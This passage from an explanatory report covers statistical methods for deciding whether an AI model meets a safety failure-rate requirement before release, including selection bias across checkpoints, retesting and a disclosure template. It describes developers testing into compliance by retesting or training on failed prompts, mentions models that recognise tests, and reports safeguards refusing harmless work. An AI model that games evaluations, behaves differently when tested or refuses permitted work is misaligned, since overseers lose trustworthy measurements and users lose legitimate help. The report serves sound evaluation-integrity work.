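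The developer should not release this model as it stands. The odds are about 8 to 1 that it misses the requirement, so releasing it would make sense only if a needless delay did more than eight times as much harm as an unsafe release. The gate was still useful. Only about 8% of candidates like this one truly meet the requirement, and passing the gate raised this model's chance to 30% before the held-out test lowered it again.

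### How different evidence would change the answer

Every row in this table uses the held-out result of 78 unsafe answers in 1,900.

| Case | Combined estimate | 95% interval | Chance of meeting 3.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 4.1% | 3.3–4.8% | 11% |
| Gate battery of 1,900 prompts, same measured rate | 3.7% | 3.1–4.4% | 35% |
| Past candidates varied by 2 points | 4.0% | 3.2–4.7% | 19% |
| Past candidates averaged 3% | 3.8% | 3.0–4.5% | 33% |
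| Past candidates averaged 7% | 4.4% | 3.6–5.1% | 2% |
| Held-out result alone | 4.1% | 3.2–5.0% | 13% |
| Held-out noise twice as large | 4.0% | 2.9–5.1% | 22% |

None of these changes brings the chance anywhere near 91%.

If the first gate used a larger battery of 1,900 prompts, a score of 2.95% should get a weight of 0.8, which raises the estimate only to 3.4%. A developer that kept the old weight of 0.5 would overcorrect to 4.0%.

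The larger battery would also have been more likely to stop this model. A model with a true rate of 4.1% passes the 475-prompt gate about 32% of the time and the 1,900-prompt gate about 14% of the time. But testing all twelve checkpoints on 1,900 prompts each takes 22,800 answers, compared with 7,600 for the 475-prompt gate followed by one held-out test.

If the record comes from models built differently, the developer can give it less weight by assuming a wider spread. FDA recommends describing a prior's influence as an effective sample size, the amount of new data that would carry the same information. By this measure, the record is worth about 475 prompts if the spread is one point and about 119 if it is two points. A mixture prior, which FDA also describes, automatically gives the record less weight when the new data disagree with it.

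The comparison group's average matters much less after the held-out test. Raising that average from 3% to 7% moves the combined estimate only from 3.8% to 4.4%.

All twelve checkpoints took the same battery, so they shared some of their noise. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured how much this matters when people choose the best of many machine learning models on a test set. Across 58 datasets, the winner's score was too high by an average of 0.27 points at the largest search budget, about a fifth of a bound based on a single model's noise. If half of the noise variance in the worked example were common to all twelve checkpoints, their ordinary average score would suggest that the shared noise was small. The gate score would then shrink to about 3.6% instead of 4.0%, and the final chance would be just under 20%.

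*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical reported standard errors for language model tests are 40–60% too small. The last row of the table assumes they are 50% too small. Under that assumption, the chance of meeting the requirement rises to 22%, but only because the evidence against the model is weaker.

### A second gate with the same prompts

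Suppose the developer skips the held-out test and runs the original battery again. The model gives 15 unsafe answers and passes again. If staff treat the two runs as independent, they get an estimate of 3.7% and a 43% chance that the model meets the requirement.

That calculation is invalid because the second run uses the same prompts as the first and so repeats any error that came from choosing them. If half of the noise variance comes from the choice of prompts, averaging the two runs cuts the variance only from 1 to 0.75. The correct estimate is 3.9%, with a 33% chance of meeting the requirement, which is only about three percentage points higher than before the second pass.

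### A failed model that engineers patched and retested

Now suppose engineers train the model on the 78 prompts it failed, and it gives only 25 unsafe answers when they rerun the held-out set. That score is useless as an estimate because the set now includes prompts the model was trained on.

Suppose the patched model then gives unsafe answers to 61 of 1,900 prompts from a new sealed set, or 3.2%. The developer can reasonably start from the old version's estimate of 4.07% and add uncertainty for the patch's unknown effect. If the developer judges that one percentage point of uncertainty is enough, the combined estimate is 3.3%, with an interval of 2.6–4.1% and a 77% chance of meeting the requirement. If the patch had no effect on the true rate, both held-out results would count equally, and the estimate would be 3.7%, with a 41% chance of meeting the requirement.

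Drug manufacturers face a similar temptation when a batch fails a laboratory test. According to FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), inspectors have found firms repeating a test until it passes and then ignoring the failure, which the agency calls "testing into compliance". FDA wants firms to set the maximum number of retests in advance. Firms may discard a failing result only if they can show what went wrong in the test. Otherwise, they must report every result.

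The FDA also warns against hiding a failure in an average. If a drug must contain 90–110% of its labelled dose, results of 80%, 85% and 105% average an acceptable 90%, although two of the three fail. An AI developer can combine results from independent prompts, because each is a sample from the same failure rate. But it should also publish each result separately, so that readers can see that there was a failed attempt.

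Developers can use tests built from known failures, such as those in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), to guide a repair, but they need other prompts to estimate the repaired model's failure rate.

### What the developer can do next

**Release with limits.** A filter that stops some unsafe answers could make the whole system meet the requirement. In the original case, the filter would have to catch at least 22% of unsafe answers to raise the chance of meeting the requirement to 91%, assuming the developer knew the catch rate exactly. In practice the catch rate is also an estimate, so the developer should test the model and filter together on fresh prompts.

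Limits also block legitimate work. In September 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms: Claude Fable 5.1 for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. It acknowledged that Fable's safeguards would still block some harmless requests. For the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic said that safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but some users met far more refusals. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that one independent tester saw refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions, and another on about 35% of its long tasks. Anthropic adopted these limits because of what the models could do, not because the models had missed a failure-rate target.

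**More testing** is worthwhile only if the answer is still in doubt. For the original model, another 5,700 fresh prompts would have only about a 1% chance of raising the probability to 91%. For the patched model, which starts at 77%, the chance is about even. Jiang and Yang use two thresholds, approving above one, rejecting below the other, and testing further in between. The developer should fix both thresholds and the maximum number of prompts before it starts.

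**Retraining and using a new held-out set** requires a training run, new prompts and a delay. It may be the only option, because if the twelve checkpoints' true rates vary independently, there is about a 37% chance that none meets the requirement. Developers sometimes accept delays. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, quotes court testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, that the committee twice formally asked for models to be delayed. The quoted testimony does not include the reasons for the requests.

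**Tighten the gate.** A lower pass mark stops more unsafe models, but also more safe ones.

### The cost of stricter gates

The next table compares five rules on 1,000 candidates like those on record, about 80 of which truly meet the requirement. In the last two rows, models that pass the gate also take a 1,900-prompt held-out test, and the developer combines the results as above.

| Rule | Safe models released | Unsafe models released | Share of safe models held back |
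|---|---|---|---|
| 475 prompts, pass mark 3.59% | 52 | 107 | 34% |
| 475 prompts, pass mark 2.17% | 14 | 8 | 82% |
| 1,900 prompts, pass mark 3.59% | 60 | 43 | 24% |
| First gate, then at least a 50% chance of being safe | 40 | 9 | 50% |
| First gate, then at least a 91% chance of being safe | 18 | 1 | 77% |

Tightening the small gate is a poor choice because the 50% rule releases about as many unsafe models as the tightened gate and nearly three times as many safe ones. The larger gate releases fewer unsafe models and more safe ones than the original, but it still releases 43 unsafe models.

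The developer's 91% rule holds back more than three-quarters of the safe models. After a gate score of 14, a model could give only slightly more than 50 unsafe answers on the held-out test and still reach 91%. A model with a true rate of 3% would exceed that limit more than half the time. The rule still has the lowest total loss of the five if an unsafe release is ten times as bad as a needless rejection. Counting a needless rejection as 1, its total loss is about 70, compared with about 130 for the 50% rule and 1,100 for the original gate. If the two errors are equally bad, the 50% rule has the lowest loss.

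A developer that finds the rejections too damaging should lengthen the held-out test before it lowers the required chance. Rejecting a safe checkpoint matters less if another from the same training run is ready for testing.

### A template for the published result

Few published documents give enough information to repeat these calculations. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) examined a random sample of 198 model cards for fine-tuned language models. Only three gave results from more than one training run, and none reported how often runs failed. Kaur reviewed nine public safety disclosures and found only one harm rate with exact counts of both failures and trials.

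Even exact counts can be ambiguous. Kaur's example is the card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers can't tell how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. A report should therefore say whether it counts prompts or responses. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends also giving the standard error and the number of groups of related questions, because accounting for those groups can more than triple the standard error.

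In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask for the exact model version, the number of runs, checks on the grader, and any result that would overturn the conclusion. They do not ask for a correction for selection. Hu and Tang recommend publishing a held-out score and its standard error alongside the score used for selection.

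The template below combines these ideas, with entries for the original invented model.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Candidates tried | 12 checkpoints of one model; 1 passed; exact version of that checkpoint |
| Runs of each battery | Gate: once per checkpoint. Held-out test: once, on the checkpoint that passed. No retests or changes to prompts or grading |
| Raw gate score | 14 unsafe answers to 475 prompts, one answer each (2.9%); pass mark 17 |
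| Held-out score | 78 unsafe answers to 1,900 prompts, one answer each (4.1%, standard error 0.46 points) |
| Corrected estimate | 4.1%, 95% interval 3.3–4.8%; comparison group averages 5% with a spread of 1 point |
| Requirement and decision | At most 3.6%, with at least a 91% chance of meeting it; estimated chance 11%; not released |
| Causes of error not covered | Harms the grader consistently misses; related prompts; a model that recognises tests; requests unlike those in the battery; changes to the model after testing |
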